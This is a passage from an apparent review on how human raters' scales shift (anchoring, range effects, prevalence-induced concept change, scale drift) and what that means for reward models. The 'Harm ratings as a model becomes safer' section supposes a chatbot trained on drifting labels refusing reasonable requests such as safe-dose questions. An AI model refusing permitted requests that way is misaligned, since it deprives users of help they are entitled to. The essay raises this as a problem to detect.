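Another possible explanation is that referees compare the first foul of a match with the worst fouls they remember from their careers, and later fouls with the milder ones seen that day. This also predicts fewer early cards, but it does not explain why the number of performances people *expected* made a difference in the gymnastics experiment.

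Unkelbach and Memmert expect the effect to be stronger in longer series, because the first item is then less likely to be among the most extreme. They also suggest that the effect may be stronger in experts than in novices if experts worry more about consistency. *Motivational Drivers for Serial Position Effects* (2023) found something similar in legal decisions, which grew more lenient later in a series, especially among experienced decision-makers. This shift persisted over breaks, which counts against fatigue as the cause. But growing more lenient is different from using both extremes more, so the finding supports a role for motives in general more than for consistency in particular.

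If the account holds for people who rate robots, a rater might give an excellent clip a 1 when it comes first but a 2 when it comes later. This would do little harm if the rater soon began using the whole scale, because only the first few labels would be wrong. But a rater who wants to be consistent might keep giving such clips a 1 and save the 2 for something better, so the early caution would affect later labels too.

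Waiting until the end of a series to give any grades might avoid this, and Unkelbach and Memmert cite preliminary evidence that it does. They also warn that judges may still form opinions during the series and not revise them enough. Even if waiting works, a rater would struggle to remember a hundred robot clips.

### A reference answer worth 100

Researchers sometimes deliberately give raters a common starting point. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) had 77 crowdworkers score chatbot responses by magnitude estimation, with no upper limit. Some saw a reference response with a stated value of 100. The workers scored readability (how fluent and easy to understand a response was) and coherence (whether it fitted the conversation).

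When workers scored both qualities on one screen, the average score was 59 without the reference and 73 with it. With a separate screen for each quality, the averages were 61 and 69. Santhanam and colleagues interpret the higher scores as anchoring on the number 100.

A more innocent explanation could account for at least part of the shift. In magnitude estimation, a reference value defines the unit, so a 73 should mean that a response seems 73% as good as the reference. Without a reference, workers choose their own units, so their average rating need not match the average given with one. The reference also included a text as well as a number, and workers may have changed their minds about the chatbot responses after reading a better one. Santhanam and colleagues note that they could not separate the effect of the text from that of the number.

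Agreement among workers usually rose as well. They measured it with the intraclass correlation, for which 1 means perfect agreement.

| Layout | Quality | No reference | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen | Readability | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Both on one screen | Coherence | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Separate screens | Readability | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Separate screens | Coherence | 0.15 | 0.73 |

A developer who pools ratings would welcome most of these changes, but workers who all lean toward the same number will agree more even if they judge the responses no better. Santhanam and colleagues had no independent measure of quality, so their results cannot show whether the reference made the scores more accurate.

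### The pull of the item just before

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for the influence of the previous item in several existing datasets. For numerical scores, they fitted this equation:

score = a + b × previous score + c × true quality + noise

If the previous item has no influence, b is zero. It is positive if scores lean toward the previous one and negative if they lean away from it.

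The clearest results for numerical scores come from machine translation. Crowdworkers used a slider from 0 to 100 to judge how well translations preserved the original meaning, in batches of 100 translations. Among reliable workers, a previous score one standard deviation higher raised the next score by 0.03 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 among workers who had failed the quality checks.

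The previous item's pull on reliable workers' ratings weakened from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last third. Mathur and colleagues suggest that workers were still calibrating their scales at the start. A worker without a settled scale has little except the previous item to compare against.

Translations that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a bad one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because everyone who rated a batch saw it in the same order and so shared the same bias.

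A b of 0.03 would predict a gap of only about 0.07. The equation may understate the pull because it measures true quality by the workers' own average, which contains the shared bias. The translations that followed good ones may also have been better by chance.

Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker the items in a different random order, so that the bias is no longer shared and averages out across workers. This would not help a reward model trained on a single rater who sees each item once, but the bias is so small that it probably adds little to the rater's other errors.

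Whether workers' answers shift toward or away from their previous answer depends on the task. When workers made yes-or-no judgments, such as whether one sentence followed from another, they tended to avoid repeating their last answer. They may have expected the answers to alternate, or the previous item may have made the next look different by contrast.

Ratings of emotion in news headlines showed a slight negative sequence effect among all workers, but it disappeared among those whose scores correlated well with the experts'. Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, cite Mathur and colleagues for sequence effects in emotion ratings, but these results give little support for such effects.

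An example of contrast comes from Gailit and colleagues' own project, in which annotators scored how subjective 1,000 texts were on a scale from 0 to 100. One annotator later said that after several subjective texts in a row, they may have started looking for signs of objectivity and scored the next texts as more objective than they otherwise would have. This is one person's recollection, but the effect it describes is the opposite of the pull in the translation ratings, so a single correction is unlikely to suit every task.

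Gailit and colleagues also mention a 2024 paper by Beck and colleagues that reports order effects in labels for hate speech and offensive language. *Annotation Sensitivity*, an earlier paper by Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), examined how question order affected both such labels and the models trained on them. In its experiment, 917 people labelled 3,000 tweets under five procedures. When people labelled all their tweets for hate speech first and offensive language second, they marked 54.4% of tweets as offensive, compared with 59.0% in the reverse order.

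Kern and colleagues then trained a separate language model on the labels from each procedure. Agreement between the models' predictions about offensive language, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.68 to 0.90. Some disagreement was inevitable because different people labelled the tweets for each model. The experiment varied the order of questions, not of items, but it suggests that seemingly minor choices about how to collect labels can affect what a model learns.

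### Whether free extension removes the reserve

If raters hold back extreme grades in case a later clip deserves them more, letting them extend the scale should remove that reason. A rater could give the first excellent clip a 2 and still give a better one a 3.

*Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) provides some indirect support. In experiments with more than 5,000 people, participants estimated unknown quantities by adjusting a starting number. They were less likely to adjust beyond a given amount when it was close to the largest adjustment allowed. A scale with plenty of room may therefore make large moves feel less extreme. But a rater whose highest grade so far is 2 might also feel that giving a 3 is extreme.

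There are other reasons to doubt that extension would solve the problem. In a pilot for Zhang and colleagues' first experiment, six people could merge two bins and create a new one elsewhere after 10 and 20 trials. They found this so difficult that the researchers dropped the option. Adding a grade at the end of a scale is simpler because it requires no merging, but raters may still prefer holding a grade in reserve to changing the scale.

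Raters may also save a grade for examples they know could come later. At least one bin was still empty after 30 arcs in 74 of 234 blocks, compared with 19 of 243 for whole numbers. Everyone knew that an arc could be as large as a full circle, but in some blocks no arc exceeded a half circle, so people may have saved the top bin for larger arcs that never appeared. Similarly, someone who knows how well a robot can walk might save the top grade for a perfect walk, even if allowed to add more grades.

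Kharyal and colleagues' study of self-chosen scales cannot answer this question because it had no fixed-scale group for comparison. Its guidance and practice clips would also have reduced raters' need for caution on any scale.

The gymnastics experiment could be adapted to test whether letting raters extend the scale removes their need to hold the top grade in reserve. Researchers could tell half the raters to expect one clip and the other half to expect a hundred, and within each half give some raters a fixed scale and others one they can extend. Everyone would then grade the same excellent clip. If extension does remove the need for a reserve, expecting a hundred clips should make raters avoid the top grade only when the scale is fixed.

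## How the range and mix of items shift ratings

The other items in a batch can shift a rater's grades long after the first few examples. *Range-frequency theory*, proposed by the psychologist Allen Parducci in the 1960s, predicts how large these shifts will be.

### Range-frequency theory

According to Parducci, people compromise between two tendencies. The *range principle* is the tendency to give each rating class an equal share of the span between the worst and best items seen. The *frequency principle* is the tendency to use each class equally often. Tripp and Brown (2016), in *Being paid relatively well most of the time*, give the formula as

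J = wR + (1 − w)F

J is the judgment, from 0 for the lowest possible to 1 for the highest. R is the item's position between the lowest and highest items:

R = (item − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

F is the item's rank position. If there are N items and the item is the i-th from the bottom,

F = (i − 1) / (N − 1)

The weight w is between 0 and 1. At 1 the rater follows only the range principle, and at 0 only the frequency principle. Estimates from experiments have often been near 0.5.

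Suppose a rater with a w of 0.5 sees an output of quality 40 in one of two batches. The grade on a scale from 1 to 5 is 4J + 1.

| Batch | R of the 40 | F of the 40 | J | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 90 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 3.25 |
| 10, 40, 70, 80, 90 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 2.25 |

The same output is rated a full point lower in the better batch, even though the best and worst outputs are the same in both batches. When the ratings are pooled, the output's rating from the weaker batch could therefore place it above a slightly better output rated in the better batch.

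The average grade moves in the opposite direction. If no two items tie, F always averages 0.5, so only R can change the average. R averages 0.35 in the first batch and 0.6 in the second, so the average grades are 2.7 and 3.2. A rater who followed only the range principle would give averages of 2.4 and 3.4, so the frequency principle halves the difference between the batches' average grades.

A new extreme item changes R for all the others, but extending the scale can keep their ratings from shifting. Suppose the clips range in quality from 30 to 90, and a rater with three classes follows only the range principle. Each class covers 20 points, with cut-points at 50 and 70. Then a clip of quality 10 arrives. If the rater must keep three classes, the cut-points move to about 37 and 63, and a clip of quality 65 rises from the middle class to the top one. If the rater adds a fourth class at the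 bottom, each class still covers 20 points, and the cut-points at 50 and 70 do not move.

The old cut-points stay exactly where they were only because the new clip lies one full class width below the old minimum. A clip of quality 25 would also be the worst so far, but dividing the new range into four equal classes would move the old cut-points to 57.5 and about 74.

Adding a class doesn't remove the influence of the frequency principle. The new class starts with a single clip, so a rater who wants to use all classes equally would have to move other clips into it. The raters in Kharyal and colleagues' study left some classes with only one clip, so they can't have followed this principle strictly. But Parducci later reported that people who make up their own categories follow the same two principles as people who are given a fixed set.

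### Tests with payments and waiting times

Parducci's theory competed with an older account by Harry Helson, in which people compare each item with an average of what they have encountered. Parducci set out his model in a 1965 paper, *Category Judgment*. In 1971 he and Perrett published experiments on how ratings depend on the spacing of the items and how often each one appears. In *Do Student Evaluations of University Reflect Inaccurate Beliefs or Actual Experience?*, Brown, Wood and colleagues (2014) count these experiments among the early evidence for the theory.

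Parducci also tested it with money. People repeatedly chose one of three cards, received the payment on it and rated their satisfaction. They were more satisfied on average when most payments were near the top of the range than when most were near the bottom.

In Tripp and Brown's version of this experiment, 40 students each turned over 69 cards worth an average of 14 credits. Half the students saw mostly cards near the top of the range, with a few much lower. The other half saw mostly cards near the bottom, with a few much higher. On a scale from 1 to 7, average satisfaction was 4.49 in the group with mostly high cards and 3.77 in the other. Helson's account predicts no difference if people compare each card with the average, because both groups had the same average. Rank alone also predicts no difference, because F always averages 0.5. The difference therefore points to the range principle.

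Tripp and Brown also fitted models to each student, after excluding three who seemed to have misunderstood the task. The full range-frequency formula fitted 21 of the remaining 37 students best, while range alone and rank alone each fitted eight best. This makes ratings harder to correct, because if w varies from person to person, two raters who perceive the same quality and start with the same scale will come to give different ratings when the mix of items changes.

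Brown and colleagues isolated the effect of rank. They gave students a list of 11 waiting times for feedback on their work and asked whether each would count as prompt. Two of the lists ran from 9 to 63 days and included waits of 23 and 49 days. The 23-day wait was the second-shortest in the first list and the fifth-shortest in the second, and students were less satisfied with it in the second. The 49-day wait was the tenth-shortest in the first list and the seventh-shortest in the second, and students minded it less in the second. R for each wait was the same in both lists, so it can't explain either difference.

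Brown and colleagues argue that an item's rating may depend on its rank alone. In their account, people compare the item with a sample of others that come to mind and count how many it ranks above. They extended this model to also reproduce the effects usually attributed to range.

The sample can also come from outside the list a person is shown. In a second experiment, students' satisfaction with their own university depended on where they believed it ranked among others, and these beliefs varied widely. People who rate chatbots may likewise compare an answer with those of other chatbots they have used. If so, two raters who have used different chatbots would judge identical batches against different samples.

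### When one kind of item becomes rare

The mix of items can also change while people are rating. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students a series of 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue half of the spectrum throughout. For the other, that share stayed at 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6%. By the end, the second group was calling dots blue that it had earlier said were not blue, while the first group's answers had hardly changed.

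Levari and colleagues call this *prevalence-induced concept change*, meaning that people widen a category as its cases become rare. The effect also appeared when the researchers told people in advance that blue dots would become less common, and when their share dropped suddenly instead of gradually. When blue dots became more common, people narrowed the category.

Asking people to be consistent did not prevent the change. In one experiment, some participants were told to give a dot the same answer if they saw it again, and others were told the same and could also win one of five $10 bonuses for consistency. The statistical estimate of the effect was 22 with no such request, 28 with the request alone and 15 with both the request and the bonus. The bonus may have reduced the effect a little, but participants who could win it still widened their idea of blue.

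The same thing happened with more complex judgments. When threatening faces became rare, people judged more of the ambiguous faces to be threatening. In the last experiment, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching but tell them it relieves itching. As clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

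These participants were all Harvard students, and they gave yes-or-no answers rather than graded ratings. But a yes-or-no answer is a scale with two rating classes, and the change amounts to a shift in the cut-point between them.

Range-frequency theory can explain this shift. Suppose colours run from 0 for very purple to 1 for very blue, the dots are spread evenly within each half, and a person with a w of 0.5 says "blue" whenever J is above 0.5. When half the dots are blue, R and F are equal for every dot, and the cut-point is at 0.5. When only 6% are blue, a dot at 0.5 has 94% of the others below it. Its F rises to 0.94 and its J to 0.72, so the person now calls it blue. The new cut-point is at about 0.35, where R is 0.35 and F is 0.66. The range of colours has not changed, so the whole shift comes from the frequency principle.

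Levari (2022) later adopted this explanation himself, arguing in *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change* that the older theory accounts for the effect and offers a way to remove it.

A rival explanation is that the shift comes only from the influence of recent items and answers, which is present even when the mix is stable. Suppose a person calls an ambiguous dot blue 60% of the time after a purple dot and 40% of the time after a blue one. If purple and blue dots are equally common, the person calls the ambiguous dot blue 50% of the time. If only 6% of dots are blue, the ambiguous dot nearly always follows a purple one, and the person calls it blue 59% of the time. Researchers who modelled such sequential effects in Levari and colleagues' experiments could predict the size of the concept change from participants' behaviour.

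The existing data may not distinguish these accounts. Mühlbauer, in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, replicated the colour result in two experiments. Range-frequency theory and a model in which people keep adjusting their cut-point both predicted the size and time course of the shift. The accounts should differ most in how long they predict a shift will last. A short run of blue dots should undo it if only the last few items matter, but recovery should be slower if people compare each dot with a long remembered series.

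Simulated raters may not reproduce the effect. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, a 2025 paper on whether AI models can serve as theories of human thinking, reports that a standard model for sequential learning shows the opposite effect, favouring the category that has become more common. A developer who tests a rating method only on such a model could expect ratings to shift in the wrong direction.

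### How feedback can reverse the shift

Airport screeners and radiologists have the opposite tendency, missing more of the things they look for when those things become rare. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) mention studies in which the share of missed targets rose from 10% to 30% or 40% only because targets became less common.

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, such as finding a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. On average, rarity made people about 1.8 standard deviations more reluctant to report a target. The shift was almost one standard deviation larger in experiments where people learned after every answer whether they were right. Small studies tended to have larger shifts, so the true average may be lower.

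Feedback changed the size of the shift in these searches, but it can reverse the shift when people sort items into categories. Caruso and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people widened a rare category without feedback and narrowed it with feedback.

Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, suggest why. Someone who mostly answers "no" and is repeatedly told this is correct learns that targets are rare and becomes more reluctant to say "yes". Without feedback, they can't tell whether targets are rare or they are saying "no" too often, in which case it makes sense to say "yes" more readily.

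But people do not always widen a category when it becomes rare and they get no feedback. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed blast cells, which are often a sign of leukaemia. The share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20% partway through each block of trials. With feedback, novices became more reluctant to report a blast cell. Without it, those who had already done the feedback block didn't shift in either direction, apparently because they were still cautious from that block. Medical professionals showed a broadly similar pattern, with a smaller shift under feedback.

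*How one block of trials influences the next* reports a similar result for images of skin lesions. Without feedback, people widened the rare category slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. Feedback in one block also affected answers in the next.

Lyu and colleagues conclude from their review of earlier work that widening is most reliable when people get no feedback, don't know how common the cases are, and are judging a category with no clear standard. The standard is less clear for colours and ethics than for guns. Levari and colleagues' forewarned participants still widened the category, which is consistent with the second condition because they knew that blue dots would become less common but hadn't been told how rare the dots would be.

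### Whether perception changes or only the labels

A rater who gives the output of quality 40 a lower grade in a better batch may see it as worse, or may see it the same way but use the grades differently. Asking for comparisons instead of grades should avoid the problem if only the use of grades changes, but comparisons could also be affected if the rater's perception changes.

*Illusory inconsistencies in judgment* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2019) shows that labels can shift a long way by themselves. More than 500 people marked the size of a single number, either 2 or −2, on an unnumbered slider from "very very small" to "very very large". On a hidden scale from 1 to 10, the average rating was 2.37 for −2 and 1.58 for 2, though presumably nobody believes that −2 is larger than 2. Leong and colleagues' explanation is that −2 brings negative numbers to mind and looks less small among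 them.

Leong and colleagues also show how easily a rating scale can create such a result by accident. In a well-known earlier experiment, people rated 9 as larger than 221 on a scale from 1 to 10. Leong and colleagues got the same result with that scale, but people rated 221 as larger on the slider and on a scale from 1 to 1,000. About half the people who rated the number 9 on the 1-to-10 scale gave it a 9, as if they had been asked where it falls between 1 and 10.

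Studies of rare targets also suggest that the change is in how people use labels. Researchers separate *sensitivity*, or how well a person can tell targets from other items, from the *criterion*, or how much evidence the person needs before saying "yes". Across the visual search studies, rarity changed the criterion considerably but had no reliable effect on sensitivity. This doesn't rule out a change in perception, because if every dot looked slightly bluer, people would still be just as able to tell the dots apart.

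The best evidence for a change in perception comes from a task without category labels. Mühlbauer had people judge how similar colours were. In one condition, the colours came equally from two categories, and in the other, 90% came from a single category. The perceived distances between colours differed between the conditions. A shift in how people used the word "blue" can't explain this result, because the task didn't involve naming colours. But people may have changed how they judged similarity rather than what they saw.

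Both kinds of change may occur together. A perceptual change probably poses only a modest risk to comparisons, since a rater would still tend to prefer the same output of a pair even if the two seemed closer together. But the rater might choose it less consistently, and the Bradley-Terry model would then assign the pair a smaller reward gap. Researchers could test for this by having raters compare the same pairs within different batches.

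### Harm ratings as a model becomes safer

Developers ask raters to flag harmful answers and then train the model to give fewer of them. If the training works, harmful answers become rare, just as blue dots and unethical proposals did in the experiments. Raters might then start to flag borderline answers they would once have let pass. This is an inference from experiments on dots, faces and research proposals, which did not test people rating AI systems, but the conditions are similar. Raters may receive no feedback on individual answers, may not know how common harmful answers are, and have to apply a category with unclear boundaries.

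Suppose raters check 1,000 answers from an early version of a model, of which 300 are clearly harmful and 200 are borderline. They flag all the clear cases and 30% of the borderline ones, or 360 answers. A later version produces 40 clearly harmful answers and 200 borderline ones. If raters kept the same standard, they would flag 100 answers. If they instead flag 60% of the borderline ones, they flag 160. The measured harm rate then falls by 56%, rather than the 72% it would have fallen under a constant standard.

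A reward model trained on the later labels would also learn to penalise more of the borderline answers. Using it to train the chatbot could make the chatbot refuse reasonable requests, such as questions about safe doses of a medicine. Each round of training could make clear cases even rarer and shift the standard again.

Feedback could reverse the error. If a developer tells raters after each answer whether their label was right, the raters will mostly hear that "harmless" was correct. They may then become too reluctant to flag anything, as people searching for rare targets do, and miss some of the few harmful answers left. A developer therefore needs to know whether raters received this feedback before guessing which way their labels have shifted.

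Whether a moving standard is a mistake depends on the purpose of the rating. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out, but a police officer should not start treating jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls. A developer who wants raters to pick the best of several answers may not mind if their standard rises as the model improves. But a developer checking whether the model has become safer needs "harmful" to keep the same meaning over time.

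Letting raters extend their scale would not help much here, because the extreme cases are disappearing. A rater who grades harm from 0 to 3 and no longer sees anything that deserves a 3 has no reason to add a 4, and may be tempted to give 3s to milder answers. Converting each rater's grades to ranks would not help either, because the frequency principle already makes the grades depend partly on rank.

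A more direct remedy would be to add harmful answers from older models to each batch, so that the share of clear cases stays the same. Caruso and colleagues describe similar experiments in visual search, which inserted short runs with many targets and feedback into long runs with few targets. People remained more willing to report targets afterwards. For harm ratings, though, raters would have to keep reading harmful material that the current model no longer produces.

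## Scale drift and how to detect it

A person who rates clips for several days may become stricter or more lenient even if the clips are equally good throughout. *Scale drift* is recalibration by the same rater over the course of the work. Anchoring keeps early standards in place, while drift moves them, so the response function now depends on the time t:

rating = f_t(perceived quality)

Ratings can change over time for reasons other than scale drift. The table shows how each cause would affect the grades of old clips if the rater graded them again.

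| Cause | What changes | Grades of old clips |
|---|---|---|
| Scale drift | The cut-points between classes | Clips of similar quality move the same way, and their order doesn't reverse |
| Random inconsistency | Nothing lasting | Some rise and about as many fall |
| Fatigue | The rater's attention | They vary more late in a session and may recover after a break |
| Changed priorities | What the rater values | Some kinds of clip gain and others lose |
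| Real change in the items | The quality of new clips | They stay the same |

These patterns can overlap. For example, a tired rater may choose the middle grade more often, which raises low grades and lowers high ones, much as a smaller slope would.

Falling agreement between raters is even harder to interpret. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) cites a collection of Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá texts on which annotators agreed less from batch to batch. The collection's developers did not investigate why. The annotators may have been tired, their scales may have drifted apart, or the later texts may have been harder.

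Raters can also get better at the task. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled attempts at social influence in the same texts before and after their main work. Their two sets of labels agreed only moderately, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51 for experts and 0.39 for non-experts. They also took 5.9 minutes per text the second time, down from 6.6. If they had learned something, their later labels would be better, and correcting them to match the earlier ones would be a mistake. The evidence for learning is slight, though, because agreement between experts rose only from 0.383 to 0.405 and agreement between non-experts didn't rise.

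### Response shift in health research

Health researchers have studied changing standards, which they call *response shift*, for decades, partly because some patients with life-threatening diseases report a stable or improving quality of life. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort et al., 2021) traces the term to a 1979 study of a programme meant to reduce dogmatism. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although in interviews they described the programme as beneficial. The researchers suspected that participants now judged themselves by a different standard, so they proposed asking people at the end to rate their starting point again, a method now known as the *then-test*.

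A widely used definition divides response shift into three kinds of change:

- **Recalibration.** A patient rates back pain as 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. After the extreme pain of a kidney stone, the patient rates the same back pain as 3.
- **Changed priorities.** After a car crash causes lasting disability, relationships may matter more to a person's quality of life than physical abilities do.
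- **A changed concept.** After a depression, a person may count exhaustion as part of mental health, having previously thought of it as physical.

Only recalibration counts as scale drift here. Vanier and colleagues point out that response shift, unlike random measurement error, is systematic, so collecting more ratings would not average it out.

Brill, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift in hearing related quality of life after cochlear implantation*, used the then-test with 17 people who received an electronic hearing implant. The patients' average score on a quality-of-life questionnaire rose from 52.3 out of 100 before surgery to 67.7 after at least six months with the implant. They then switched the implant off and rated their life before surgery again, giving an average of 59.3. So 7.0 points of the apparent 15.3-point improvement came from a change in how patients rated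 the same past state, and 8.4 remained when they rated both states by their new standards.

The then-test depends on memory, and two other patients declined to take it because they doubted they could remember their earlier state well enough. The 17 who took it may instead have rated how they felt that day with the implant off. Brill and colleagues think this unlikely. Surgery usually destroys any remaining hearing, yet patients rated the past as better than they had at the time. People who expect a treatment to help may remember their past as worse than it was, but that would have lowered the 59.3. The sample was small, there was no comparison group, and the researchers' listed affiliations include a company that makes these implants.

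Response shift seems to be common but usually modest. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies, 130 of which found some response shift. Most of those studies tested for it in many places, however, and it appeared in only 793 of 4,868 tests. Median recalibration effects were mostly between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations. Even a large shift on one question can barely change the main result. In *Response Shift After Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Targeting Severe Fatigue*, the shift on "I tire easily" was 0.89 standard deviations, but correcting for it changed the estimated effect of therapy on overall fatigue only from 2.05 to 2.02.

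Sawatzky and colleagues describe a method that resembles scale extension. People imagine the best and worst lives they could have, treat these as the top and bottom of a ladder, and place their current life on it. Later they make a new ladder and mark where the old top and bottom belong. The new ladder continues past both ends, so the old worst life can sit below the new worst life. If both ladders run from 1 to 10 and the old ends now belong at 3 and 9, a linear conversion turns an old score of 4, which was a third of the way up, into a 5. A developer could similarly ask a rater who has extended a scale to place the old best and worst clips on the new scale.

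### When quality and time rise together

A robot that is still learning makes drift hard to detect, because its later clips tend to be better. If the rater's slope stays the same and only the offset drifts,

change in average rating = slope × change in average quality + change in offset

Suppose the average rating is 5 out of 10 in each of three rounds, and the slope is 1, so each rating is the robot's quality plus the rater's offset. The robot may have stayed at quality 3 while the offset stayed at 2, or its quality may have risen from 3 to 5 to 7 while the offset fell from 2 to 0 to −2. Both produce the same ratings, and more ratings of the same kind won't show which happened. Rising ratings are ambiguous too, since the rater may have become more generous.

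The experiments in which Kharyal and colleagues collected simulated ratings during training would have had this problem if the raters had been human. Their program chose clips from the robot's 50 most recent runs, so old behaviour dropped out of the sample. It also took some clips from runs that the current reward model scored highly, so the mix depended partly on earlier ratings.

Independent information about quality can help detect scale drift. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* describes a statistical method that predicts each person's scores from other data and checks for a growing gap between predicted and observed scores. It needs at least three rounds of measurement. For a robot, distance walked could serve as the predictor, but it would be only a partial measure of quality, since a complete one would make human ratings unnecessary.

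### Feedback that follows the agent's behaviour

Research on people who train robots interactively gives reason to expect raters' standards to rise as performance improves. TAMER, an early algorithm, treats a trainer's feedback as depending only on how good an action is. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan et al., 2017) found that the numbers people give also depend on the agent's *policy*, meaning how it currently tends to act.

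*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) gives the example of a trainer who generously rewards a small improvement, stops rewarding it once the agent makes the better move consistently, and may later criticise the same move. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) calls this a useful teaching strategy, in which people praise imperfect actions that are a step forward and criticise them once the agent can do better.

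MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm called COACH for this kind of feedback. It treats the trainer's number as an estimate of the action's *advantage*:

advantage = expected result of the action − expected result of the agent's current behaviour

Suppose an action leads to a result worth 6. Its advantage over the agent's usual result is +2 when the usual result is 4, 0 when it is 6, and −2 when it is 8. A trainer who rates the action +2, then 0, then −2 as the agent improves is rating its advantage consistently, but would seem inconsistent to anyone who assumed the ratings measured the action's quality.

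MacGlashan and colleagues proved that COACH converges to a local optimum with such feedback and used it to teach several behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended the method to agents that learn directly from images and tested it in Minecraft.

These trainers guided an agent as it acted, whereas people who rate clips for a reward model usually judge finished behaviour. But a rater who watches a robot improve over several days might also start to grade progress. The rater could then use a 1 to mean "no better than usual", while the developer still takes it to mean "mediocre". Developers could reduce this risk by telling raters whether to judge the clip itself or its improvement over earlier ones.

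### Repeat items, random order and reference items

A *repeat item* is an item shown again later to the same rater to check for scale drift. Its quality hasn't changed, so any systematic change in its grades must come from the rater or the circumstances of the rating. Raters can watch an old clip again, whereas patients who re-rate a past state have to rely on memory.

In the example with flat ratings, the developer could mix clips from the first round into the third. If the scale hasn't moved, the old clips should average 5 again. If the offset has fallen from 2 to −2, they should average 1, and the new clips' average of 5 would then mean the robot has improved by 4 points.

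A single repeat is weak evidence of drift because raters are also inconsistent at random. Suppose a rater's grades for the same clip have a standard deviation of 0.6 of a class. The difference between two grades then has a standard deviation of about 0.85, and the average difference over n repeats has a standard error of 0.85/√n. Ten repeats are enough to reliably detect only a shift of more than half a class, while 40 are enough to detect one of about a quarter of a class.

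The repeats should also cover the whole range of quality. When the earlier rater's cut-points moved up, clips of quality 4 and 8 dropped a class but clips of quality 2 and 6 did not. A developer who repeated only clips of quality 2 and 6 would miss the change.

Repeated items can make raters look more consistent than they are. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) used recurring phrases in medieval Latin documents to check one annotator's consistency over weeks and months. The paper describes its results as an upper limit for the whole collection, because consistency is easiest on repeated phrases. Raters may also recognise a clip and remember its grade, which is a reason to leave a long gap between repeats and not announce them.

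Rating clips in random order also helps detect drift. Early and late clips should then be equally good on average, so a steady fall in ratings suggests that the rater has become stricter. Random order also makes drift affect good and bad clips alike, so it adds noise to comparisons between them without favouring either. Full randomisation isn't possible for a robot that is still learning, because all the clips must exist before rating starts. The nearest substitute is to mix old clips into each new batch.

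*Fixed reference items* are a small set that every rater sees at regular intervals. Unlike repeats chosen separately for each rater, they can also show whether raters are drifting apart. They don't by themselves show why the grades changed. Sawatzky and colleagues, for instance, classify changed ratings of a fixed description of a patient's health as a sign of changed priorities, not recalibration. The order of items helps separate these two causes, because a change in cut-points can't put a worse clip above a better one. If a rater who consistently preferred fast walking now consistently grades smooth walking higher, their priorities have probably changed.

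Even a clear drop in the grades of old clips may be temporary. An old clip looks worse among better ones, as range-frequency theory predicts, so the rater might go back to the earlier grades if the original mix of clips were restored. Showing some repeats in a batch with that mix would test this.

### Eighty hidden repeats

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) included hidden repeats in a study of the phrase "rather than" in papers on language technology. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 sentences from papers published in 2019 and 2026 as annoying, legitimate or unsure, without seeing where each came from. They worked in two batches on different days, and in each batch 40 early sentences came back later in random positions, for a total of 80 repeats per annotator.

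| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats with the same label | 61 of 80 | 67 of 80 |
| Repeats that changed to "annoying" | 3 | 2 |
| Repeats that changed from "annoying" | 4 | 0 |
| 2026 sentences labelled annoying, first batch | 11.5% | 5.6% |
| 2026 sentences labelled annoying, second batch | 11.6% | 10.0% |

Annotator 1 changed about a quarter of the labels on repeated sentences, but the share of sentences they labeled annoying stayed flat between batches, which looks like random inconsistency. Annotator 2 was more consistent on the repeats, but the share they labeled annoying nearly doubled between batches, though it was flat within each batch.

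The repeats could not detect this jump because each one appeared in the same batch as its original. Even if all 80 pairs had spanned the two batches, a rise of 4.4 percentage points would have changed only about three or four labels. Repeats are a weak test of drift in a rarely used label, unless the developer chooses borderline cases to repeat.

It's also uncertain whether Annotator 2's standard moved. The rise over the whole labelling order was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the second batch contained different sentences. It had a smaller share of 2019 sentences, which the annotators almost never found annoying. But people tend to narrow a category when its cases become more common, so this change in the mix should have lowered the rate if it had any effect. A more plausible influence is that the researchers had analysed the first batch before they labelled the second.

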